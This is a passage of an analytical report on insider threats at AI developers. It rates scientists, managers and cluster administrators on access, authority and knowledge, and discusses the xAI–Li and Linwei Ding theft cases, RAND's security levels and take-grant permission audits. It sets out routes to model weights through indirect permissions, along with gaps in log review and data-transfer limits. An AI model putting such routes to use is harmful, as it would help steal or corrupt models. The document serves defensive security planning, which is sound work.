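| SL5 draft | Access to covered models and critical infrastructure | Probably a middle level, but the top level or an escort in a Red Zone |
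| RUSI's matrix, by analogy | Type of access, for each risk | Medium for theft, high for reconstruction |
| IAEA attributes | Access, authority and knowledge, for each act | (0, 2, 2) for weights, (3, 2, 3) for insights |

The largest difference appears if the company stops requiring the security officer's signature. The manager's authority over access to the weights then rises from 2 to 3, and she becomes much like the IAEA's headquarters manager, whose false order honest staff might carry out. Yet she is still a basic insider and a user of the internal model. Her access in RUSI's matrix stays the same, and her sensitivity level rises only if the detailed definitions take approval powers into account. A scheme based on access can miss a serious change in what a person could do when their own permissions stay the same.

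### Sorting by access alone

There is a good case for using access as the main test. A company's computer systems already record who may open which files, so software can count the people with each level of access and an auditor can check the result. The same test applies to an intern and a vice-president, and it doesn't require guessing what either has learned. Regulators can also track the numbers over time. Suppose a developer reports that 3,000 people can use its best internal model, 200 can fine-tune it and 40 can access its weights. If 60 people can access the weights three months later, the regulator can ask the developer to explain the increase.

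The figure of 40 would not show that eight managers decide who joins the group. But the company could count those managers almost as easily, since a system that handles access requests has to record who may approve them. Auditability therefore does not justify leaving out formal authority. It is a stronger reason not to count informal authority, such as that of a senior scientist whose suggestions junior colleagues treat as instructions. No permission record shows this authority, and two auditors could reasonably disagree about who has it.

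Knowledge is even harder to measure. Records of past access help partly, because they show which documents a person has opened even if that person can no longer open them, but they do not show what someone learned in a meeting or worked out alone. If a developer instead put everyone with access to valuable research in the top level, that level would include most of its researchers and do little to identify which of them need closer checks.

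The most workable compromise would be to count everyone who has or can request access to the weights, and to count separately everyone who can approve those requests. Managing knowledge would instead require limiting who learns the most valuable methods and judging each role individually. These judgements are less reliable than a headcount, but without them the research manager would be classed as low-risk for the act she could most easily carry out alone.

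### Motive, skill and the chance of detection

The danger an insider poses also depends on motive. Ratings of access, authority and knowledge omit it by design because they describe positions, but a developer still needs evidence about it. Delaney and colleagues suggest reporting how many people the company's checks have flagged, and they treat a low number as reassuring if the vetting is thorough. A low number may also mean that the checks miss people. Delaney and colleagues concede that even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate the risk, and that foreign agents are especially difficult to catch.

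Skill overlaps with knowledge but is not the same. A person may know exactly where the weights are and how the company protects them, yet lack the technical ability to copy them. At an AI developer, an internal model can quickly narrow this gap. Delaney and colleagues count an internal model's help as part of an insider's means, and recommend measuring how much more it helps than publicly available models do. A more capable internal model could therefore make all its users more dangerous at once, even if their permissions and positions stayed the same. The developer would need to review low knowledge ratings after each such release.

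Hurel and colleagues describe access to computing infrastructure as the hardest kind of access to detect and revoke. The chance of detection depends on an insider's surroundings as much as on the job, so ratings of positions alone are a poor guide to it. Two administrators with identical permissions could pose very different risks if a colleague reviews the logs of only one of them.

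## Research scientists

Research scientists invent and test training methods. They read colleagues' code and results, run experiments on the cluster and discuss this work every day. Few people know more about how a developer builds its models, but schemes that sort staff by access to model weights tend to rank research scientists low. Scientists rarely decide who may use a system, and they usually need permission to publish.

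The ratings below are for a scientist at a developer with ordinary controls. She runs experiments on the company's main models through software that prevents her from copying their weight files. A colleague reviews each change she proposes to the training code, and she uses the newest internal model in her work. These ratings are judgements, like all the others on this scale.

| Act | Access | Authority | Knowledge | Could she do it alone? |
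|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying model weights | 2 | 1 | 2 | No, while the software restriction holds |
| Passing on algorithmic insights | 3 | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| Corrupting a model or training run | 2 | 2 | 3 | No, while a colleague reviews her changes |
| Misusing an internal model | 3 | 1 | 2 | Yes, though monitoring might reveal it |

She scores 2 on authority for corrupting a run because a change she proposes takes effect once the reviewer approves it. If the company let scientists download weights, she would score 3 on access for copying them and could do it without anyone's help.

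Two-party authorization could limit most of these acts, but it does little to stop a research scientist from passing on insights. She has to read her colleagues' results to do her job, and she can describe them to an outsider without touching any company system.

### Why insights are hard to contain

From the second of their five levels upwards, RAND's benchmarks for weight security allow weights only on servers, never on laptops. A developer can hardly confine algorithmic insights this way, because the same training recipe may exist as code, as an internal document and in the memories of the people who developed it, and a thief needs only one of these versions. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) counts as insights both training methods, such as a new model design or a way of cleaning data, and techniques that improve a model after its main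 training or make it cheaper to run.

How easily an insight leaks depends partly on its size. A complete training pipeline may need tens of thousands of lines of code, which nobody could memorise. But experts RAND consulted said that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. Other factors are how many staff need the insight for their work, where they store it, and whether outsiders can infer it from a model's behaviour. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's value and how hard it is to steal.

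A recipient needs chips, data and engineers to use a stolen insight. The insight loses value once others discover the same thing or something better, which may take weeks or years.

A rough calculation shows how quickly that can happen. According to RAND's report, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. An insight that cuts the computing needed by a factor of *s* therefore puts a rival about 8 × log₂(*s*) months ahead, if the rival would otherwise have kept pace with that trend. Halving the computing gives a lead of about eight months, and quartering it gives about sixteen. The trend is an average, so the formula is a poor guide to any single insight, but it suggests that a scientist who left three years ago is usually less of a concern than one who left last month.

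### RAND's five levels of protection

RAND's main remedy is compartmentalization, which the IAEA also recommends. The report illustrates it with a fictional scientist, Dr. Chen, who selects training data. Another team has found a recipe that trains models with much less computing power than competitors need, and she wants to know how its efficiency depends on the data. At a company with no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and she saves it to her laptop.

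Each level adds measures to the one below and should withstand a more capable adversary.

| Level | Adversary | Examples of added measures | How Dr. Chen gets her answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Monitoring of key devices, private test versions of models | She reads the full recipe in the other team's files |
| 2 | Opportunistic professional hackers | Need-to-know sharing, permissions based on roles, exit procedures for leavers | Her manager obtains a summary |
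| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Formal compartments, sensitivity labels, an insider-threat programme, no personal devices | An authorized researcher writes a summary without the techniques, and a logged channel delivers it |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, two-person access to sensitive insights, strict travel rules | Two people approve the summary, and her copy carries a unique mark |
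| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolated buildings, government clearance or its equivalent, no remote work on insights | She does not know who holds the recipe; a security officer reviews the summary and staff hand it over on physical media |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave the choice of level to developers. A company might reasonably aim for level 4 on its weights and level 2 on its insights if it thinks adversaries are more likely to target the weights.

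At level 1, once Dr. Chen has read the file, her access to the recipe and her knowledge of it are both 3 on the 0 to 3 scale. From level 2 upwards, she sees only a summary, so both are about 1. Compartmentalization therefore keeps her knowledge rating low, whereas withdrawing her access after she has read the file would not reduce it.

Tighter security does much less about the scientists who devised the recipe, because they know all of it at every security level, even in the isolated building at level 5. According to RAND's report, a recruited insider could still take whatever is in their own compartment. Compartments limit how many insights one person can give away, which helps a developer whose lead comes from many small improvements more than one whose lead comes from a single idea that takes a minute to explain.

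### What compartments cost, and what developers do

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect levels 1 and 2 to impose little burden, level 3 to cause noticeable friction, and levels 4 and 5 to change how a company operates. At level 5, staff in the most sensitive compartments may work in only one compartment, which is especially awkward because AI researchers often combine ideas from several areas. A summary answers Dr. Chen's question, for example, but if she had seen the full recipe, she might have noticed something she had not thought to ask about.

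Experts judged how much these measures would hinder research, but nobody in the study measured how much research a compartment prevents. The experts mostly agreed that strong measures were necessary and burdensome, and disagreed about when the protection justified the burden. Only one of the 20 participants was listed as an expert in AI research. Security specialists know what the measures require, but researchers would be better able to say what work they would lose.

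Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices criticized its internal arrangements in a Reuters article of November 2026, which The Indian Express carried after a recording device was found in an OpenAI conference room. They said that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, and that anyone with access to the code could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's density may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search that much material. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a site for storing code, and on Slack, a workplace chat service.

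OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository does not contain all its code, the critical details of its models or their weights. One of the five also said the company had restricted access to sensitive work. In August, according to one person familiar with the matter, the executive leading an internal security effort moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure.

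The two accounts are partly compatible, since many projects could have been visible in the shared repository while the most valuable ones were elsewhere. The absence of weights reduces concern about theft of a finished model, but is little evidence of whether insights were protected. Outsiders cannot check the stronger part of OpenAI's reply, which concerns the models' critical details. If the company is right, an ordinary scientist there would rate 3 for access to many routine projects and much lower for the most sensitive ones.

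An earlier incident shows that employees' conversations, like code, can contain sensitive information. In 2023 an outsider broke into OpenAI and took details about its GPT-4 model. OpenAI said that the intruder reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. If so, every employee had access to details that the intruder thought worth taking.

The Indian Express describes a similar tension at Anthropic. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to keep a fairly open research culture to attract staff and encourage exchanges that lead to breakthroughs. In late October 2026, the security start-up Cathedral Systems said it had entered Anthropic's systems and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive model details. Anthropic said the data included business contacts and basic account records. If Cathedral's claim is accurate, those channels posed the same kind of risk as OpenAI's.

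Competition also discourages companies from creating compartments. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". This is one person's view, but it fits RAND's account of the trade-off. A company notices immediately when a new compartment delays work, but it may never learn that the compartment prevented a theft.

### xAI's case against Xuechen Li

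A lawsuit against a former engineer shows how one insider can combine access and knowledge. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Xuechen Li, who had joined in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers and helped to develop and train its model, Grok. According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), Li had access to and responsibility for components "across the entirety of xAI's technology stack". The company also says that this access was restricted and controlled, and that it gave him the access only for his job.

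xAI alleges that on 25 July 2025 Li copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage. He resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI. On his last day, 1 August, he signed a statement that he had returned all company material. xAI says that it found the copying on 11 August, in a routine review of security logs, and that Li then admitted taking files, both in meetings with his lawyer present and in a handwritten statement.

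Li's side said little in court about the substance of the allegations. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that at a hearing on 2 September his lawyer conceded that the judge would issue a temporary restraining order, but objected that parts of it might force Li to incriminate himself in a possible criminal case. Two weeks later, Li had not yet responded to the allegations in court filings, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Breaks Ground in Trade Secrets Suit* (2025). Judge Rita Lin found enough evidence for the temporary order, which requires much less evidence than proving the claims at trial.

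xAI also sued OpenAI, which OpenAI (2025) called "groundless" in its formal answer. Judge Lin finally dismissed that suit on 15 June 2026. As Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports, she held that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything, or that its engineers knew he might have. Her ruling concerned OpenAI's conduct and left the claims against Li undecided. They remain allegations.

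If the allegations are true, access mattered most. xAI accuses Li of planning to take its "entire code base", far more than anyone could remember. The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google employee whom a jury convicted in January 2026, also centred on documents. Knowledge would have helped Li judge what was valuable and use it elsewhere. Authority hardly mattered, since the alleged copying needed nobody's approval. Formal compartments might have limited what he could reach, but a start-up with 20 engineers needs some of them to work across the whole system.

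xAI lists background checks, security training and confidentiality agreements among its safeguards. By its own account, the log review was what revealed the copying, 17 days after the event and eight days before Li was due to start at OpenAI. No log would have recorded an idea that he simply remembered.

### Files can be deleted, memories cannot

The remedies in the case were designed mainly for files. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required Li to surrender his devices and accounts for examination and return any confidential papers. It also barred him from working on generative AI for OpenAI or any other competitor of xAI, and from discussing the subject with their staff. These bans would end once xAI confirmed the deletion of its confidential information in his possession, which an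 examiner can verify for a laptop but not for a person's memory.

California law gives a former employer little more. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an analysis by the US law firm Beck Reed Riden, explains that the state rejects the doctrine of "inevitable disclosure". That doctrine lets a court act because someone's new job is so similar to the old one that they will inevitably use the former employer's secrets. In California the company must show that somebody actually acquired, disclosed or used a secret improperly. Li remained bound by his confidentiality agreement, but knowing xAI's methods was not itself misappropriation.

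It is hard to prove that a rival used stolen information, even when files were copied. In an earlier case about self-driving cars, a court took a rival's implausibly fast progress as a sign that it had used stolen code. Beck Reed Riden notes that this inference is weaker in AI, where companies constantly release new capabilities and cannot fully explain how their own models work. A method that a researcher remembers would be even harder to trace, because there may be no copied file to look for.

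Knowledge can also pass between employers during ordinary recruitment. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* reports that Judge Lin called questions about an engineer's past projects a "routine" part of hiring and declined to treat them as an attempt to induce theft. A candidate who answers such questions honestly can still reveal more than the former employer would like.

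### Two kinds of knowledge

In the IAEA's scheme, knowledge mainly helps an insider reach something else. A person who knows every procedure at a nuclear store still needs somebody to bring the material out. With algorithmic insights, an insider can take the knowledge itself. If an insight is small enough to remember, the ratings (0, 0, 3) are a sufficient combination, because a person with no access and no authority can pass it on.

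A former scientist fits that description exactly, but a classification that rates current positions leaves former scientists out. The experts in RAND's study considered leaks through former employees feasible for even the least capable adversaries. Some former employees may not realise that what they remember is proprietary, and would be unwitting insiders in the IAEA's sense if they still worked there.

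The scheme would be more accurate if it separated knowledge of the asset from knowledge of the defences. Knowledge of the asset would mean understanding it well enough to explain or reproduce it. Knowledge of the defences would mean understanding how the company protects the asset and would notice its loss. The table applies this distinction to passing on a training method, comparing the scientist with a security engineer. The engineer maintains the monitoring systems, has only restricted, logged access to research files, and needs a second approval to change the monitoring.

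| Position | Access | Authority | Knowledge of the asset | Knowledge of the defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research scientist | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Security engineer | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

A single knowledge rating would have to combine the last two columns. If the rater took the higher figure, both would score 3, and the security engineer would wrongly appear able to reveal the method from memory. If the rater took the lower figure, both would score 1, and the scientist would appear harmless. Averaging would give both a 2, which hides the difference. With separate ratings, only the scientist is rated as able to reveal the method from memory.

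For copying weights, the order of importance is reversed: knowledge of the defences matters more than knowledge of the model, because a thief can copy a model's files without understanding it. The scientist's single rating of 2 for copying weights combined a thorough understanding of the model with a slight understanding of its protection.

The rating for the scientist's knowledge of the defences may be too low. SC Media's *What the recent xAI case taught us about insider risk*, a trade-press commentary, points out that trusted employees learn how their company classifies data and which transfers it approves. A scientist who has worked under the controls for years might deserve a 2. This knowledge would not affect her ability to pass on what she remembers, but it could help her copy files unnoticed.

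The two kinds of knowledge also need different remedies. When a security engineer leaves, the company can make much of the engineer's knowledge obsolete by replacing passwords and keys and changing its monitoring. It cannot make knowledge of a research method obsolete without giving up the method, so it can reliably limit knowledge of the asset only before people acquire it.

Separate ratings also make some dangerous partnerships easier to see. The scientist knows what is worth stealing and the engineer knows how the company would detect the theft, so together they score 3 on both kinds of knowledge. A developer might therefore avoid letting either of them approve exceptions to the rules for the other.

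The split does not solve the problem of former staff. For that, a developer would need to supplement its ratings of positions with a record of which compartments each person entered and when they left. Each entry could have a review date based on how long the insights are likely to stay valuable. The company could use the record to identify whom to remind of their obligations and which methods a new competitor might already know, but it could not control what those people remember.

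## Cluster administrators and infrastructure engineers

Cluster administrators keep a developer's machines running. They install software, create accounts, manage storage and repair faults, often at short notice. Infrastructure engineers write the software that divides a training run among thousands of chips and moves data between them. Few people in either group have subordinates, and both groups rarely decide what the company researches. But an administrator can often open the files that hold the model weights, while a research scientist may be able to use the weights only through software that prevents copying.

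The ratings below are judgements about an administrator at a developer with ordinary controls. He can change permissions on the cluster by himself, although company policy requires a manager's request first. Another team reads the logs of his actions. Knowledge of the asset is rated separately from knowledge of the defences.

| Act | Access | Authority | Knowledge of the asset | Knowledge of the defences | Could he do it alone? |
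|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying model weights | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Yes, though the logs might reveal it |
| Passing on algorithmic insights | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Only for code and documents stored on the cluster |
| Corrupting a model or training run | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Yes for spoiling a run, but a subtle change to a model would take research skill |
| Misusing an internal model | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Yes, though the logs might reveal it |

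The main danger from administrators is that they could copy the model's weights, which is the least of the dangers from scientists. Their limited understanding of the model would not stop them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission takes a similar view of such jobs and includes network administrators in its list of functions that need closer checks.

### Two meanings of authority

The most debatable figure in the table is the 1 for authority. It fits the administrator's formal role, because he commands nobody and is supposed to make only the changes that others request. But if he gives an account permission to read the weights, that permission works whether or not a manager asked for it. Authority includes the power to carry out operations, so someone could reasonably argue for a 3.

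The disagreement arises because a manager and an administrator have different powers over the same permission. The manager may decide who receives it but usually needs someone else to change the setting. The administrator can change the setting without the manager, although company rules don't allow the administrator to decide who receives the permission. A single rating for both powers would hide this difference.

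A workable convention is to count official decisions as authority, and anything a person can reach by changing or borrowing permissions as access. The administrator then still rates 1 for authority but 3 for access, even if he is not on the list of people who may read the weights. This also avoids counting the same power twice. But it makes access harder to rate, because a list of permissions is no longer enough to determine it.

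Computer security researchers have studied this difficulty for decades, although they use "authority" in yet another sense. In *Paradigm Regained*, a 2003 paper on access control, Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission, which covers what someone may do directly to a thing they can reach, from authority, which also covers effects they can bring about through others. In their example, Alice may read a file and Bob may not, but Alice sends Bob copies of the text. Bob therefore has authority to read the file without permission to do so. What Bob can do depends on both Alice's permissions and her behavior.

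Indirect access is access that a person can gain through a chain of permissions, though no single permission grants it. An administrator who can change the permissions on the weight files has indirect access to the weights, even if he has never opened them.

Miller and Shapiro explain that current permissions show whether a person may read a file today. Whether that person will ever be able to read it depends on what other people and programs do, which nobody can generally foresee. An analyst can still use the permissions alone to calculate an outer limit on the access the person could gain. If the file falls outside that limit, the analyst can reliably rule out the person ever reading it. This is valuable to a developer because it holds even if everyone misbehaves. If the file falls within the limit, the person might be able to read it at some point.

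Miller and Shapiro criticise this calculation for treating every program as hostile. Some programs exist to enforce security, and ignoring them makes a system look more dangerous than it is. They recommend accounting for how such programs behave, which gives a tighter limit. An audit of insiders could do the same for software that the company has tested. It should not rely on the good character of staff, because its purpose is to find out what a disloyal employee could do.

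### The take-grant model

Calculating the outer limit can be hard. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that, in a very general model of permissions, no algorithm can always tell whether a given user could ever gain a given permission. *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (Lipton and Snyder, 1977) gives a fast way to answer that question in the more restricted take-grant model.

Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, describes it as a graph. Each user or system is a point, and an arrow from one point to another shows which rights the first holds over the second. Some rights are ordinary, such as the right to read. Two others, "take" and "grant", let rights spread. Users can change the graph by four rules:

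- **Take:** if *x* holds the take right over *y*, then *x* may acquire any right that *y* holds.
- **Grant:** if *x* holds the grant right over *y*, then *x* may give *y* any right that *x* holds.
- **Create:** *x* may create a new user or system and hold any rights over it.
- **Remove:** *x* may give up rights that it holds.

Files and other passive systems can hold rights but cannot apply the rules.

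If every point is a user, *x* can obtain a right if and only if someone already holds it and a chain of take or grant arrows connects that person to *x*. Bishop explains in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* that the arrows may point either way, because two users who cooperate can pass rights in both directions. He calls the largest group of users connected this way an island. Any right that one member holds can reach all the others, so a developer might vet everyone on an island to the standard it applies to the most powerful member.

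Passive systems make the conditions more complicated, but the test remains fast. Its running time is proportional to the total number of points and arrows in the graph, so a developer could repeat the test whenever permissions change.

This test assumes that everyone cooperates, so it overstates what a lone insider can do. Snyder therefore also asks when a user can acquire a right without any of its original holders granting it, which he calls theft. He measures "conspiracy" by the smallest number of users who must act for a right to reach someone. If only one user must act, and that user is the one who gains the right, they can acquire it without a colleague's help.

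### An audit of five people and systems

A hypothetical developer has three people and two systems that matter for its weights. A custodian looks after the weights, which are kept in a weight store. A permission service grants read access to the store, and holds that access itself so that it can grant it to others. An administrator maintains the permission service. A deputy covers for the administrator during holidays and may use any of the administrator's permissions.

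| Person or system | Direct permission |
|---|---|
| Custodian | Read the weight store |
| Administrator | Take from the permission service |
| Deputy | Take from the administrator |
| Permission service | Read the weight store |
| Weight store | None |

A list of people with permission to read the weights would contain only the custodian. To find indirect access, an auditor applies the take rule until it produces nothing new:

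1. The administrator can take from the permission service, which can read the store. The administrator can therefore acquire the right to read the store.
2. The deputy can take from the administrator, who can take from the permission service. The deputy can therefore acquire the right to take from the service.
3. With that right, the deputy can also acquire the right to read the store.

The custodian gains nothing because they have no take or grant rights. The table shows how the access ratings for copying weights change. In the last column, the permission service issues a right only after an independent second person has approved it.

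| Person | Direct permissions only | With indirect access | With a second approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custodian | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Administrator | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Deputy | 0 | 3 | 2 |

The deputy's 3 is the most useful result because nobody intended it. The company made two decisions that were each reasonable alone: it gave the deputy broad permissions for holiday cover, and it gave the permission service a right it needs. A company that vetted only people with direct permission to read the weights would have checked just one of the three who can reach them.

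The audit also helps the company choose a remedy. Giving the deputy a few specific permissions instead of all the administrator's lowers the deputy's access to 0 but leaves the administrator's at 3. Requiring a second approval for new access rights lowers both to 2 but leaves the custodian at 3, because the custodian already has the right to read the store. To lower the custodian's rating, the company would also have to require a second approval for reading the store.

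The approver must also be someone whose permissions neither the administrator nor the deputy can acquire. For instance, if the administrator approved the deputy's requests, the deputy's broad permissions might cover both roles. The auditor can check this by repeating the calculation with the right to approve as the target instead of the right to read.

A real audit would need a richer model, because the basic rules cannot express conditions such as "only with a second signature" or "only until Friday". *Practical Take-Grant Systems*, a doctoral thesis at Purdue University, proposes three extensions to the model and uses them to look for weaknesses in an existing computer system. It concludes that a suitably extended model can serve this purpose.

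A graph of rights also shows little about who knows what. Bishop points out that a user who sees a document gains its information without gaining any right to the document. He gives separate rules for tracing where information could flow, but they don't show whether anyone passed it on. An audit of permissions would therefore be much better at finding routes to the weights than at identifying who has learned a training method.

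### What three common controls reduce

Two-party authorization lowers an administrator's access, whereas it lowers a manager's authority. If the company applied the rule to permission changes, an administrator could prepare a change, but the software would make it only after someone else approved it. His official authority would remain 1, while his access to the weights would fall from 3 to 2 because he would need a second person's approval. In Snyder's terms, the smallest conspiracy would rise from one person to two.

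The approver has to understand the request, and for technical changes that person may well be another administrator. Members of a small team could routinely approve one another's requests and become complacent, as the IAEA warns can happen in long-standing pairs. A second person may also not be awake when a fault occurs at night. A developer could let one administrator act alone in an emergency and have someone outside the team review the action immediately afterwards, but that administrator's access would be 3 again during the emergency.

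Time-limited access means that a permission expires unless someone renews it. If an administrator needs to work on the weight store for two hours a week, a permission that covers only those hours leaves him without access for the other 166. This reduces his access, but less than in proportion to the hours removed, because insiders can choose when to act. His rating should stay at 3 if he can start a session whenever he likes, and fall to 2 if someone else must agree to each session.

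Expiry is more dependable for removing permissions that people no longer need. An engineer who moves to another team loses the old permissions even if nobody remembers to cancel them, and each lapsed permission removes an arrow from the graph. For this to work, any rights the engineer passed on during the session must expire too.

Limits on outgoing data restrict how much can leave a protected network in a given time. They suit model weights because the files are so large. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) puts the files' size in the terabytes and notes that copying them would be trivial for someone with unrestricted access. If a model's weights took up 2 terabytes and the limit were 2 gigabytes a day, moving them out would take 1,000 days, by which time the model would probably be obsolete.

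A limit of 2 gigabytes a day on outgoing data lowers the access rating for copying weights from 3 to 2, but it does almost nothing to prevent the other acts. Two thousand pages of technical documents, at 100 kilobytes a page, come to 0.2 gigabytes, a tenth of the daily allowance. Corrupting a training run requires no outgoing data. If an administrator who can read the weights can also change the limit, the rating should remain 3. The company therefore needs to give control of the setting to someone else.

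None of these controls reduces what the administrator knows about the defences, and he needs most of that knowledge to do his job.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how widely AI developers use such controls. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) modelled a generic developer from public documents and assumed that it had some combination of limits on outgoing bandwidth, access controls that involve several people, hardware security keys, divided networks and central monitoring. They warn that public sources describe some of these controls and that others are reasonable assumptions, so the list is not evidence that any particular company has all of them.

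Carlucci and colleagues also found that the public documents describe mechanisms that enforce access rules but do not identify who writes the rules. They stress that companies may have someone in this role without disclosing it. Whoever writes the rules has considerable authority, because the rules determine what every administrator may do. The researchers also note that code reviewers judge individual changes and not their cumulative effect. In the example of the deputy, a reviewer could approve each permission separately and never see the route to the weights.

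### The NSA after Snowden

The US National Security Agency had to reconsider its trust in technical staff after Edward Snowden, who had worked as a systems administrator, leaked classified documents in 2013. That experience makes his case closer to a cluster administrator's than most thefts of company secrets are.

Anne Neuberger, the NSA's chief risk officer after the leaks, told AI Frontiers how the agency responded. Two authorized people must now approve high-risk tasks, including decisions that involve sensitive data. The agency also monitored staff for unusual behaviour and used independent audits to find breaches of its security rules. Neuberger said it had to recognize that "trusted insiders could pose real threats", and under the new procedures it treated every individual as a possible risk.

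Unlike the second approval, monitoring and audits leave all three ratings unchanged. They make the agency more likely to notice misuse, which could deter someone or limit the damage.

Neuberger's account is good evidence of what the NSA changed, but it doesn't measure how well the changes worked, and she helped lead them. An AI developer could copy some of the changes more easily than others, because it can require a second approval in software but lacks the government's powers to investigate its staff.

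The burden of strict rules depends on how many people they cover. Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report on model weights, told AI Frontiers that most work at AI companies would not require direct permission to read a leading model's full weights. He expects the most demanding measures to affect only small groups. That is plausible for researchers, but a developer would have to count people with indirect access to be sure the group was small. In the invented company, including them raises the number from one to three.

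### The conviction of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding worked on Google's AI infrastructure and took designs and technical documents, not model weights. The original indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2024), says Google hired him as a software engineer in 2019. He helped develop software that made graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most widely used for AI, run efficiently. The job gave him authorized access to confidential information about Google's hardware, the software that ran on it and the models it supported.

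According to *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, trial evidence showed that the engineer took more than 2,000 pages between about May 2022 and April 2023 and put them in a personal online account. The pages described Google's own AI chips, its GPU systems, a network card for fast communication within its AI supercomputers, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as a single machine. During this period he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and beginning to found his own company in China. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

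The trial concerned 105 documents. Ding pleaded not guilty. His lawyers argued that the documents were not trade secrets and that much of the technology was already public in patents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). They compared the information to one piece of a puzzle, worth little without the billions of dollars Google had invested. In closing, they added that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the documents and that some carried no confidentiality notice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). They also said that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. Prosecutors replied that the documents would have let him skip much of a design process that took Google over ten years.

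On 29 January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Only the theft convictions still stand. In June Judge Vince Chhabria refused an acquittal or a new trial but left open whether Ding had intended to benefit the Chinese government (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial*, 2026). In August he threw out all seven espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit that government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He thought the evidence from late 2023 suggested only that Ding wanted to make money from the government (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

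On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison minus one day, followed by two years of supervised release, as NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, the judge called the theft "systematic" and "brazen" and ordered Ding to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing. By 19 October the US State Department had sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

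Ding's case reveals little about the power that makes cluster administrators dangerous. His job gave him permission to open confidential files, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that he needed to gain further permissions step by step. In *When Trusted Access Becomes A Threat* (McConnell, 2026), a lawyer at the US firm BakerHostetler emphasizes that Ding used authorized access and routine credentials. Requiring a second approval for permission changes would probably not have stopped him, and a daily limit designed for model weights would not have stopped him from taking documents.

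How far narrower access would have helped depends on how many employees could already open the files, which the two sides disputed. The indictment says that Google restricted the trade secrets to employees whose duties related to them, while the defence said that most of the workforce could open many of the documents. The jury found that Ding stole trade secrets, but its verdict does not establish how many people could open each file. If the defence was right, Ding's understanding of what the designs were for distinguished him from his colleagues much more than his access did.

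Google eventually discovered the theft through its own records. The indictment alleges that the company noticed a later set of uploads in December 2023 and questioned Ding, who did not mention the earlier ones. Google found the earlier uploads after learning, around 29 December, that he had presented his own company to investors in Beijing. That was about 19 months after the first upload. Logs of an administrator's work could go unexamined for just as long unless someone reviews them regularly.

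McConnell suggests strong compartmentalization, controls on data transfers and long-term analysis of behaviour to counter quiet theft of trade secrets. An administrator might instead sell network access to a criminal gang, and for that threat he suggests watching for misuse of privileges, unusual access and sudden changes in behaviour. A developer that based its monitoring only on Ding's case would probably watch documents closely and pay too little attention to changes in permissions.

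The four harmful acts also do not cover the designs Ding took, which were neither weights nor methods for training better models but could help a rival build the machines that training depends on. For passing on such designs, an infrastructure engineer who works on them might rate 3 for access, 1 for authority and 3 for knowledge of the asset, the same as a research scientist passing on insights. An administrator who only operates the finished cluster might rate 2 for knowledge of the same designs, so a developer should rate the two jobs separately even if both belong to one infrastructure team.

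## Staff who can change a model: the ByteDance intern and the Grok prompt edits

Linwei Ding only needed to open Google's documents to copy them, but an insider who wants to damage a model must be able to change something, such as the training data, the code that processes it, a run in progress, the finished weights or the instructions the model receives in use. Many employees of an AI developer can change at least one of these, because writing code and starting training runs is their daily work. At ByteDance in 2024 and at xAI in 2025, what a person could change seems to have mattered more than their rank.

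### The ByteDance intern

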